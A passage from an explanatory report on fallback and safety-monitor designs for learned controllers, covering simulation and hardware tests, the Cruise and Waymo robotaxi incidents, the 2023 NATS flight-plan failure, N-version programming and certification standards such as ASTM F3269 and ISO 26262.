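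Le Large and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table covers 1,118 scenarios with reacting traffic and shows the collisions for which the car was at fault.

| System | Collisions at fault | Steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original version | 20 | not reported |
| FlowDrive*, original version | 20 | not reported |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check and brake | 17 | 0.30% |
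| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's check and brake | 18 | 0.29% |
| Both planners without the check | 35 | not reported |
| Full Mosaic | 14 | 0.08% |

Mosaic had 30% fewer collisions than either original planner, but adding a second planner doesn't explain the whole reduction. Mosaic's emergency stop also brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about twice as hard as in the original planners. Each planner alone had 17 or 18 collisions when it used Mosaic's check and emergency stop, so combining them prevented only three or four more, a difference small enough to be chance.

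The evidence for the safety check is stronger. Without it, the combined system had 35 collisions instead of 14. Choosing the plan with the higher score isn't enough to prevent the extra collisions, even when the score penalises them.

The second planner's clearer benefit was rarer emergency braking. When one plan failed the check, the other usually passed, and both failed in only 141 of 166,806 steps. But if the planners had failed independently, both would have failed in only one or two steps. The actual number was about 100 times higher, probably because the same difficult scenes caused problems for both. Sha's reliability calculation assumes that the main component and its backup fail independently. This result suggests that the assumption can be badly wrong, even for two planners that work in very different ways.

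Combining the planners could also make driving worse. In a set of 15 scenarios that involved following another vehicle, Mosaic, which combines them, scored 92.7, while PDM-Closed scored 94.5 and FlowDrive* scored 95.1. But Mosaic matched or beat both planners in 11 of the 14 scenario types. All of these results come from simulation.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex architecture on two real machines controlled by neural networks. In both, the network and the fallback ran on the same chip, but a program called a hypervisor kept them in separate virtual machines, so the fallback could keep running if the network's virtual machine crashed or was attacked.

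The simpler machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a freely swinging rod at its end. A small neural network normally moved the arm to keep the rod upright, and a standard feedback rule served as the fallback.

Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated how close the pendulum was to the edge of an ellipsoid of recoverable states, on a scale from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1. In a demonstration, the network began to lose control of the rod after a push. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

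The monitor also handed over control if the network's answers stopped arriving on time. Late answers were a real possibility, because the slowest of 10,000 measured rounds took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The demonstration didn't have the full Simplex guarantee, because the monitor checked the rod's current state rather than predicting the next one. A bad enough command could have carried the rod out of the recoverable set before the next check. The team left out the prediction because computing time was limited. They report that this never happened in their experiments, probably because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set.

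The other machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. Its network normally kept to 1 metre per second, although the rover could reach about 3. The fallback used distances from a laser scanner to set three safety zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 in the middle one. It stopped the rover in the inner zone, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

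Nesti and colleagues tried to make the rover fail in several ways:

- **Full speed towards a wall:** They replaced the network's output with a constant speed close to the maximum. The fallback slowed the rover in stages and stopped it before it hit the wall.
- **A sudden obstacle:** They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. The monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle of the scanner.
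- **A simulated attack:** They doubled the network's commands, so the rover could drive at up to 2 metres per second. It began to weave, probably because the network had never trained at that speed. The fallback limited its speed near the walls, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

These tests show that the handover can work on real hardware, but not how often it does. Nesti and colleagues don't give failure rates with and without the fallback. In the sample run with no added faults, the network reached the end of the corridor without help from the fallback.

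The tests also show that a separate fallback can be hard to build even when its rules are simple. The rover's safe side needed two processor cores, and the team had to divide the sensors, motors and network ports between the virtual machines. Getting the two sides to communicate reliably took several attempts.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google put a learned planner in charge of cooling several of its data centres, with the existing rules as a fallback. An earlier version, introduced in 2016, only made recommendations. Operators found that carrying them out took too much effort, so the later version controlled the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the process, which repeats every five minutes:

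1. The system sends readings from thousands of sensors to the planner in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The planner discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently, and any that would break the operators' safety limits.
4. It sends the action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

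The confidence filter can reject an action that looks very good on average. For example, the planner will choose a setting with a confident forecast of 5% savings over one with a very uncertain forecast of 8%. The local check adds protection if the cloud planner has an outdated limit or a software error, although both checks would miss a danger that neither list of limits covers.

If the planner breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also turn the planner off at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. In both cases, the system switches gradually to avoid jolting the equipment. Gamble and Gao don't explain what the neutral state is, so it is unclear whether the equipment holds its last safe settings.

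The reported energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The engineers had restricted the planner to a narrow range of settings, giving up some possible savings for safety. The savings are relative to the data centres' past performance, so other changes could have contributed. The later trial by Luo and colleagues, which alternated learned and rule-based control, is better evidence of the planner's benefit, but it didn't measure how much safety the fallback added.

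Gamble and Gao report that the system was operating safely and dependably. They don't report how often it switched to the neutral state, how often operators turned the planner off, or whether either prevented overheating. The account is therefore useful mainly as an example of a carefully designed handover in a working plant.

### What NVIDIA says about the Mercedes-Benz CLA

In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a single learned model, called an end-to-end model, turns sensor data into a driving plan. The classical safety stack uses separate programs to recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a path. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows safety guardrails that check for anomalies and uncertainty, then send either the checked end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the car's controls.

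Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that when the evaluator isn't very confident, control goes "back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026). heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* describes a somewhat different role, in which the classical system checks the learned system's driving. An independent check could catch some of the confident mistakes that a confidence test misses. The car may well use both, as NVIDIA's diagram suggests.

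The European safety organisation Euro NCAP named the CLA its Best Performer of 2025. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, says the company's software contributed to the result and describes its two stacks as redundant in sensing, planning and execution.

### What outside tests measured

The safety tests covered much more than software. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the car 94% for protecting adults, 89% for children, 93% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 85% for safety assistance. Many of the points came from crash tests with dummies, and others from tests of automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The car did very well in the braking and lane-keeping tests, including 26.5 of 27 points for avoiding or reducing collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

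None of these tests turned off the classical stack or recorded which stack was in control. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, the score is the same whether the learned model, the classical stack or a separate braking function responds. When Euro NCAP explained the award, it highlighted the emergency braking and a feature unrelated to planning, a bonnet that lifts to protect a pedestrian's head.

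The award also covers only standard equipment. MB.Drive Assist Pro, the system that drives the car through city streets, is an option that was due in new cars from spring 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026), after the rating came out in December 2025. The rating may reflect other parts of NVIDIA's software, but it can't be evidence of how the optional system hands over control in city traffic.

The rating reveals little about the design. Auto Express lists the Tesla Model 3 at 87% for safety assistance, slightly above the CLA. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end networks for automated driving. The tests weren't designed to compare such networks with classical stacks, so the Model 3's higher score doesn't mean that a classical stack is useless.

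Kani reports that TÜV Rheinland, an independent German testing company, assessed NVIDIA's driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Another company, TÜV SÜD, certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. These assessments provide some assurance about how NVIDIA builds its systems, but they don't measure how many accidents the fallback prevents.

A heise online journalist tried a pre-production version of the city-driving system during a 45-minute ride in San Francisco and counted three situations that the car didn't handle perfectly. In one, it drove too close to oncoming traffic, though the journalist never considered the situation dangerous. Mercedes-Benz reported that the system made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart, so the driver would have had to intervene in one situation out of ten.

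By October 2026 the system was available in China and North America, and Mercedes-Benz planned to give selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich early access by the end of the year. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes a ride in which the car handled lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without the driver having to intervene. Once, the car turned right a little too boldly, and a cyclist had to swerve slightly. A passenger can't tell from this whether the classical stack missed the problem or had already made the turn less dangerous.

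Results from different countries may not be comparable. According to heise online, Mercedes-Benz works with NVIDIA in the United States but with Momenta in China. Mercedes-Benz's safety record in China would therefore be weak evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks.

### Missing comparisons and takeover rates

The clearest evidence that a fallback helps would come from comparing the same learned system with and without it in real use. SafetyNet and Mosaic make this comparison only in simulation. On public roads, turning off the fallback would put people at risk, and the human driver would prevent some of the accidents the comparison is meant to count.

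A safer method would be to record every plan the monitor rejects and replay it later in simulation. The traffic, the sensor errors and the takeovers would be real, although engineers would still have to simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the rejected plan. Neural Simplex already uses a similar simulation to retrain a planner while its fallback is in control.

Operators would also need to publish how often their fallbacks take over. Vitelli and colleagues give a figure for SafetyNet, but Gamble and Gao give none for Google's cooling system. Neither Kani nor NVIDIA's launch announcement gives one for the CLA. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins, without giving numbers, that drivers took over from its system about as often as from Tesla's. But driver takeovers are a different measure, because they usually mean that the whole system, including its fallback, hadn't done what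 the driver wanted.

A takeover rate is most useful together with the reasons for the takeovers. For example, two cars might each spend 1% of their time under the fallback. Engineers could replay 100 rejected plans from each car and find that 50 of the first car's plans would have ended in a collision, compared with two of the second car's. This would mean that the first car has a poor planner and needs its fallback to prevent collisions, while the second car's monitor is probably too sensitive. To find failures that the monitor missed, engineers would have to look at accidents and at moments when a driver intervened while the learned planner was still in control.

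## What happens when the fallback is itself the wrong response?

A fallback can do harm while following its rules exactly. This has happened in recent years when a fallback acted on false information about its surroundings (a robotaxi accident in San Francisco), when too many machines needed it at once (a power cut in the same city), and when it contained the same fault as the system it replaced (a breakdown of British air traffic control).

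### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

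- **7.9 seconds before:** The pedestrian starts to cross against her signal. While she is in the taxi's lane, the taxi speeds up from about 9 to 22 kilometres per hour, because a learned program predicts that she will be out of the way in time.
- **2.9 seconds before:** Oncoming traffic has made her stop in the next lane, and a car with a human driver hits her there.
- **0.8 seconds before:** The first impact has thrown her into the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi's braking command comes half a second later.
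- **Impact:** The taxi hits her at 30 kilometres per hour. Its collision software registers a side impact, although the front bumper struck her.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The taxi has run over her and come to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It starts moving again to pull over, and reaches about 12 kilometres per hour.
- **5.8 seconds after:** Her legs have made a wheel slip, which triggers a gradual stop.
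- **8.8 seconds after:** The taxi comes to rest.

Of the three automatic responses, the pullover did the harm. The emergency braking was late but sensible. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but it detected something in the road and braked in case it was a person. The gradual stop also helped, because the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases it would pull over to get out of the way of traffic. That is reasonable after a minor side collision, and the software had recorded a side collision. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the car pulled over as designed, but the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was.

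She was so close to the taxi that its body largely hid her from the laser scanners, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The software had also been tracking a pedestrian nearby until just before the impact. Koopman argues that a pedestrian vanishing from view just after being hit should be a reason not to move.

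A safety proof for the pullover would not have prevented this. Engineers might have proved that the manoeuvre never hits another vehicle, but they would have assumed that nobody was under the car when it began.

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated it. Cruise reports that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of test driving would have had about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Engineers are more likely to find such a fault by working out what the car would do if each of its estimates about a collision were wrong.

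Koopman's recommendations go further than the recall. After a collision, a car should locate every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be under it, and wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi had already started pulling over.

The fallback's role also emerged slowly. Cruise's next-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, didn't mention the dragging. Cruise (2024) later released a law firm's investigation, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials. Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. Accident statistics that record only who caused the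 first impact would attribute this case to a human driver and omit the harm the fallback caused.

### How Waymo's cautious cars blocked streets

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its robotaxis, about 1,000 of them in the city, to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

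A car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm its decision before crossing. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood still in streets that were already congested.

Waiting briefly while a person checks is a good fallback for one car, because other drivers lose a few seconds and the person may catch a mistake. For a fleet, the same rule can fail when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day with 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes for someone to respond.

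The waiting cars can also make the queue harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Even after a car gets its answer, it can't move if the car in front is still waiting for one. Smith suggests that remote staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

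San Francisco's mayor said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon.

Several experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In its later account, Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests, but didn't say how many there were or how long the waits lasted. The cause affects the remedy, because extra staff would shorten a backlog but couldn't help cars that had no connection.

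Waymo announced three changes:

- The cars will receive more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.
- The company will update its emergency plans and coordinate them with the city.
- It will keep updating its training for the emergency services, which had already reached more than 25,000 people.

The first of these deals most directly with the backlog because it reduces the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. If a remote worker would have corrected the car at one dark signal in 1,000, crossing 7,000 without checks would leave about seven mistakes uncorrected. Waymo doesn't report how often the checks changed a car's decision, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduces safety.

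Engineers could have found the problem only by simulating the whole fleet and its remote staff, or by running a disaster drill. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it, and Waymo reports that the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold disaster drills and invite city officials.

### Two flight-plan systems that stopped on the same input

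The British failure involved no learned component. NATS, which runs most air traffic control in the United Kingdom, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. A second system stands by in case the first stops. On 28 August 2023, both stopped within about 20 seconds.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

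1. A European system added extra waypoints to the airline's plan, as usual, and sent it to NATS.
2. The NATS program found where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it.
3. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the original plan.
4. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program treated them as the same place.
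5. The flight now seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program stopped itself, as designed, so that it wouldn't pass bad data to controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason.

The backup had its own power supply and data feed, and stood in a separate room. This separation would have protected against a failed computer or a broken cable. But the backup ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it could not protect against a mistake in the program. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans, none of which had contained this combination of waypoints.

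The last fallback was people typing in flight plans at seven terminals, who could handle about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a normal busy hour. NATS had four hours of processed plans stored, which gave its engineers time to find the fault. But the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, and the system sent it again each time the engineers restored the connection. The stored plans ran out at 12:32, and the engineers' first call with the software's manufacturer started at 12:39. The manufacturer found the solution within about half an hour.

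NATS kept the skies safe by restricting traffic, at one point limiting the flights covered by the restrictions to 30 an hour. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The fallback therefore met its safety requirement but performed so poorly that the disruption lasted for days.

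NATS defended the decision to stop the program. The software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, so stopping and alerting an engineer seemed safest. The review concluded that the design should have handled a plan like this better, for example by setting it aside.

In June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version of the software had a check that would have sent the plan to a person and carried on with the others. NATS hadn't known about this check, and it was lost when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021. A routine upgrade can remove a fallback if nobody has documented it.

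### Why independent programs make the same mistakes

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables a system and its fallback together. In the British case, the shared cause was a software mistake. In the Cruise accident, it was incorrect information about the situation, which led to the wrong post-collision response and would have affected any planner that relied on it. During the San Francisco blackout, one event left hundreds of cars needing help from the same remote staff at once.

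An obvious remedy for a shared software mistake is to have different people write the backup. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the classic test of this idea. Students at two American universities separately wrote versions of the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

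Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

However, the versions often failed together. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

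In one pair of programs, version 3 failed on 2,297 of 1,000,000 inputs and version 20 failed on 936. If the failures were independent, both would fail on about 2 of the same inputs (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000). They failed together on 325. Even with a perfect monitor that always picked the right answer when there was one, the pair would have failed about a third as often as version 20 alone, so the second program helps as a fallback, but far less than it would if the failures were independent.

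Some shared mistakes came from parts of the task that were hard for everyone. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. The programs that shared faults came from both universities, so the cause wasn't simply that the students had the same teachers.

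Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment used one small task and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. The most experienced real-time programmer, however, also made several of the shared mistakes. Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concludes that engineers must allow for shared failures when they calculate reliability, not that separate versions are useless. Sha's formula for a planner and its backup, by contrast, assumes that the two fail independently.

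Measuring the overlap is hard when the programs are very reliable. Suppose each of two programs fails in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for this reason, no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

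Cost used to be another objection, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program. Programs written by language models may well share mistakes, especially if they all come from the same model. A cheap second version is still worth having if it deliberately solves the problem differently, but engineers shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both versions will fail.

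### Is it safer to stop?

The two San Francisco cases seem to call for opposite rules, because Cruise's taxi should have stayed where it was and Waymo's cars should have kept moving.

The two mistakes are also connected. Before the accident, Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews, which drew intense public criticism. Koopman thinks this pressure may have encouraged the immediate pullover. A company that responds only to its last failure can easily make the opposite mistake.

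The term "minimal risk condition", used for an automated vehicle's stable stopped state, implies more safety than stopping guarantees. Koopman writes that it is "at best, a relative statement", since the risk depends on where the car stops and how it gets there. Smith objects to a related use of the term, and has argued for years that standards should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

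Whether the car should stay put or move depends on how likely each choice is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody is under a car after a collision. Staying put is then better if dragging a person would do more than 100 times as much harm as blocking the lane for a minute, and almost anyone would accept that it would. At a dark traffic signal where the car hasn't touched anything, the chance that somebody is under it is practically zero, and the harm from blocking the road grows with every extra car that waits.

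This is a reason to base the rule on contact. After hitting something it can't identify, a car should stay still until a person has looked, even if the street fills up behind it. A car that is only unsure how to proceed should wait for a limited time, then slowly clear the junction if nobody answers. This rule would also work better after an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and leave thousands of requests unanswered.

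Such a rule works only if the car reliably detects contact. Cruise's software detected a collision but misidentified its type, so the rule would have kept the taxi in place. The rule would not help someone the car had run over without detecting an impact.

### Several responses instead of one stop

Graded responses let a system match its reaction to the danger. The 2018 version of the British software had a graded response to a doubtful flight plan, but the newer version could only stop.

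The milder fallback steps can be too weak. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it couldn't safely cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Entering such water can make a car lose control.

The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. These changes restrict when and where the car drives, but they don't correct how it responds to a flooded road. This is a sensible temporary measure because a car that avoids flooded areas doesn't need to brake correctly for them. However, it depends on knowing where the floods are.

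Graded responses also take more work to verify. Engineers have to show that each step is strong enough for the situations that trigger it, and that the system moves to the next step in time. For the flooded lane, they have to prove that the car can still stop before the water if slowing down turns out not to be enough.

### Separate designs and spare capacity

The British review examined whether the two flight-plan systems should have run different software. NATS already does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. NATS said the main obstacle elsewhere is the cost of developing, connecting and checking a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that uses two different programs to process flight plans.

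This failure could have been prevented at lower cost if the main system had set aside the plan that stopped it before handing over. The backup could then have processed the next plan. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept that plan from reaching both systems. The same idea applies to a learned planner. If a camera image crashes the planner, the fallback shouldn't start by running that image through the same software.

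Setting a flight plan aside has its own risk, because the system might lose one that matters. An airline may also send a change to an earlier message. Any plan the system sets aside therefore has to reach a person quickly, along with any later changes to it.

Spare capacity would have helped too, but it is expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to enter by hand 80% of what the program handles during the seven busiest months. The failure cost between £75 million and £100 million in total, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented nearly all of such a loss more than about once every seven to nine years.

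NATS also argued that so much typing would lead to more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The review accepted both arguments, but recommended looking for smaller improvements and having skilled engineers on site when traffic is heaviest. On the day of the failure, a public holiday, the specialist engineer was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. A faster repair would have been another way to avoid running out of the four-hour store of flight plans.

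### Giving the fallback its own view of the road

None of these measures helps if the fallback receives wrong information about its surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, describes a design meant to keep a car from hitting obstacles that its learned perception misses. The design builds on an earlier one called Perception Simplex, in which a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and fixed geometric rules.

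The safety layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the detection method. More distant obstacles have to be taller. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the layer would detect any obstacle half a metre tall from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, with no delay, could then travel at up to about 22 metres per second and still stop in time.

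Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any such obstacle that the learned system missed, even one safely in the next lane. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to choose its response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

Using learned output in a safety layer is risky, and certification standards prohibit it. The paper proves that doing so preserves the original guarantee as long as neither the learned output nor obstacle detection depends on the other. A shared early step, such as sensor data cleanup, violates this condition because an error there could make both the learned system and the safety layer miss an obstacle.

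The guarantee covers only missed obstacles. If the lane estimate is also wrong, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. When both errors occur, the paper's formulas give an accident risk of 20% with Perception Simplex, 36% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with no safety layer.

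The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle that they had hidden from the learned driver. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided every time | Finished 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped every time | Finished 1 of 10 runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped every time | Finished 7 of 10 runs |

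No system hit the obstacle beside the lane, so the benefit of Synergistic Simplex there was fewer unnecessary stops. Its added caution still made successful runs slower, at about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

The design can also send the location of a missed obstacle back to the planner, so the planner can find a way around it before the safety layer has to brake. The learned driver in the first simulator couldn't accept this information, so the researchers tested this part in nuPlan with a different planner, which finished 29 of 39 runs. The two parts have not yet run together in one car, even in simulation.

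The tests also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane estimates. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the learned driver in the experiments estimates lanes and detects obstacles from the same camera and laser data. Neither result feeds into the other, which satisfies the proof's condition, but glare or heavy rain could spoil both at once. Knight and Leveson's programs had no connections and still failed together ten times as often as chance would predict.

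The safety layer also checks for obstacles ahead of the car, so it would not have detected the pedestrian under Cruise's taxi. Protecting the pedestrian would require a sensor that covers the space beneath the car, or a rule that keeps the car still whenever a pedestrian disappears next to it.

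## What do standards and laws ask of a fallback?

Some aviation and car standards let engineers use a planner with little safety evidence of its own if the monitor and fallback meet the stricter requirements instead. Rules for automated driving require a fallback but leave it to the manufacturer to show that the fallback is good enough. The EU's AI Act mentions backups only as one possible way to make a system robust.

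### How a drone can fly with an unassured planner

Aircraft software normally needs its own evidence under a standard such as DO-178C. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers an alternative, mainly for drones. The planner may be a neural network, or a car part whose source code the drone's maker has never seen, but the evidence must then come from the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the software that checks the sensor data.

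Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that engineers first determine the level of assurance the planner would have needed on its own, then apply that level to the components around it. If a planner failure could be catastrophic, those components need Level A, the strictest. The requirement is just as demanding, but the components are easier to verify than the planner.

Engineers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's planner works in winds of up to 15 metres per second, its monitor up to 14 and its fallback up to 10, the coverage ends at 10 and the drone may not fly in stronger winds.

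F3269 also requires engineers to account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They must prevent harmful jolts during a handover and have the fallback's output ready when the monitor selects it. The standard recommends against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed planner.

In ASTM's main example, a human fills the planner's role. A collision-avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot once it is clear of the terrain. The pilot is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious, so the safety argument can't depend on the pilot.

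Under F3269, engineers can upgrade or retrain the planner with few changes to the certification, though Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

Following F3269 doesn't guarantee approval, because the aviation authority decides whether to accept the evidence. Under ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, a backup earns less credit. If two independent functions protect against a catastrophic failure, one can be at Level A and the other no lower than Level C, or both can be at Level B. For a hazardous failure, one step less severe, the minimum is Level D. A neural network certified at Level D could therefore be paired with a backup certified at a stricter level to protect against a hazardous failure, but not a catastrophic one.

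### Where aviation guidance on machine learning stands

Aviation had no complete certification regime for machine learning in late 2026. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, compare guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. They conclude that all three place a learned component behind an independent monitor, limit it with hard constraints and keep a human supervising. They work for a company that builds such systems, and their summary makes the documents sound more alike than they are.

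EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. Applicants first collect evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. If they then judge the remaining risk unacceptable, they add protection, such as monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup. The backup therefore supplements the evidence about the model, whereas under F3269 it can largely replace that evidence.

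The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates models that finish learning before they enter service from models that keep learning afterward, and proposes introducing AI step by step. It is a plan of work, so it doesn't set a test that an applicant's monitor or backup has to pass.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, focuses on how developers specify, train and verify a learned component. Most decisions about monitors and backups are part of designing the whole aircraft system, which ARP4754A and its successor cover. An applicant who wants credit for a fallback will therefore probably need both documents.

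### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, rates safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. The rating depends on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The rating below A, QM (quality management), involves no special safety measures.

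Engineers can split a D requirement between two components in three ways:

| One component | The other component |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and QM as 0, each pair adds up to 4. This is only a memory aid, since the ratings aren't probabilities.

Suppose a car must never accelerate into the vehicle ahead, and that requirement is rated D. A learned planner could hardly meet D on its own. Engineers can instead develop the planner at QM, and the monitor and emergency braking at D.

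The split is valid only if each side could meet the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for faults that could spread from one side to the other, and for single causes that could disable both. If the planner and the emergency braking rely on the same camera software to find vehicles, neither will react to a vehicle that the software misses. The split is then invalid unless the camera software itself meets D. Two copies of one program, like the British flight-plan systems, wouldn't qualify either.

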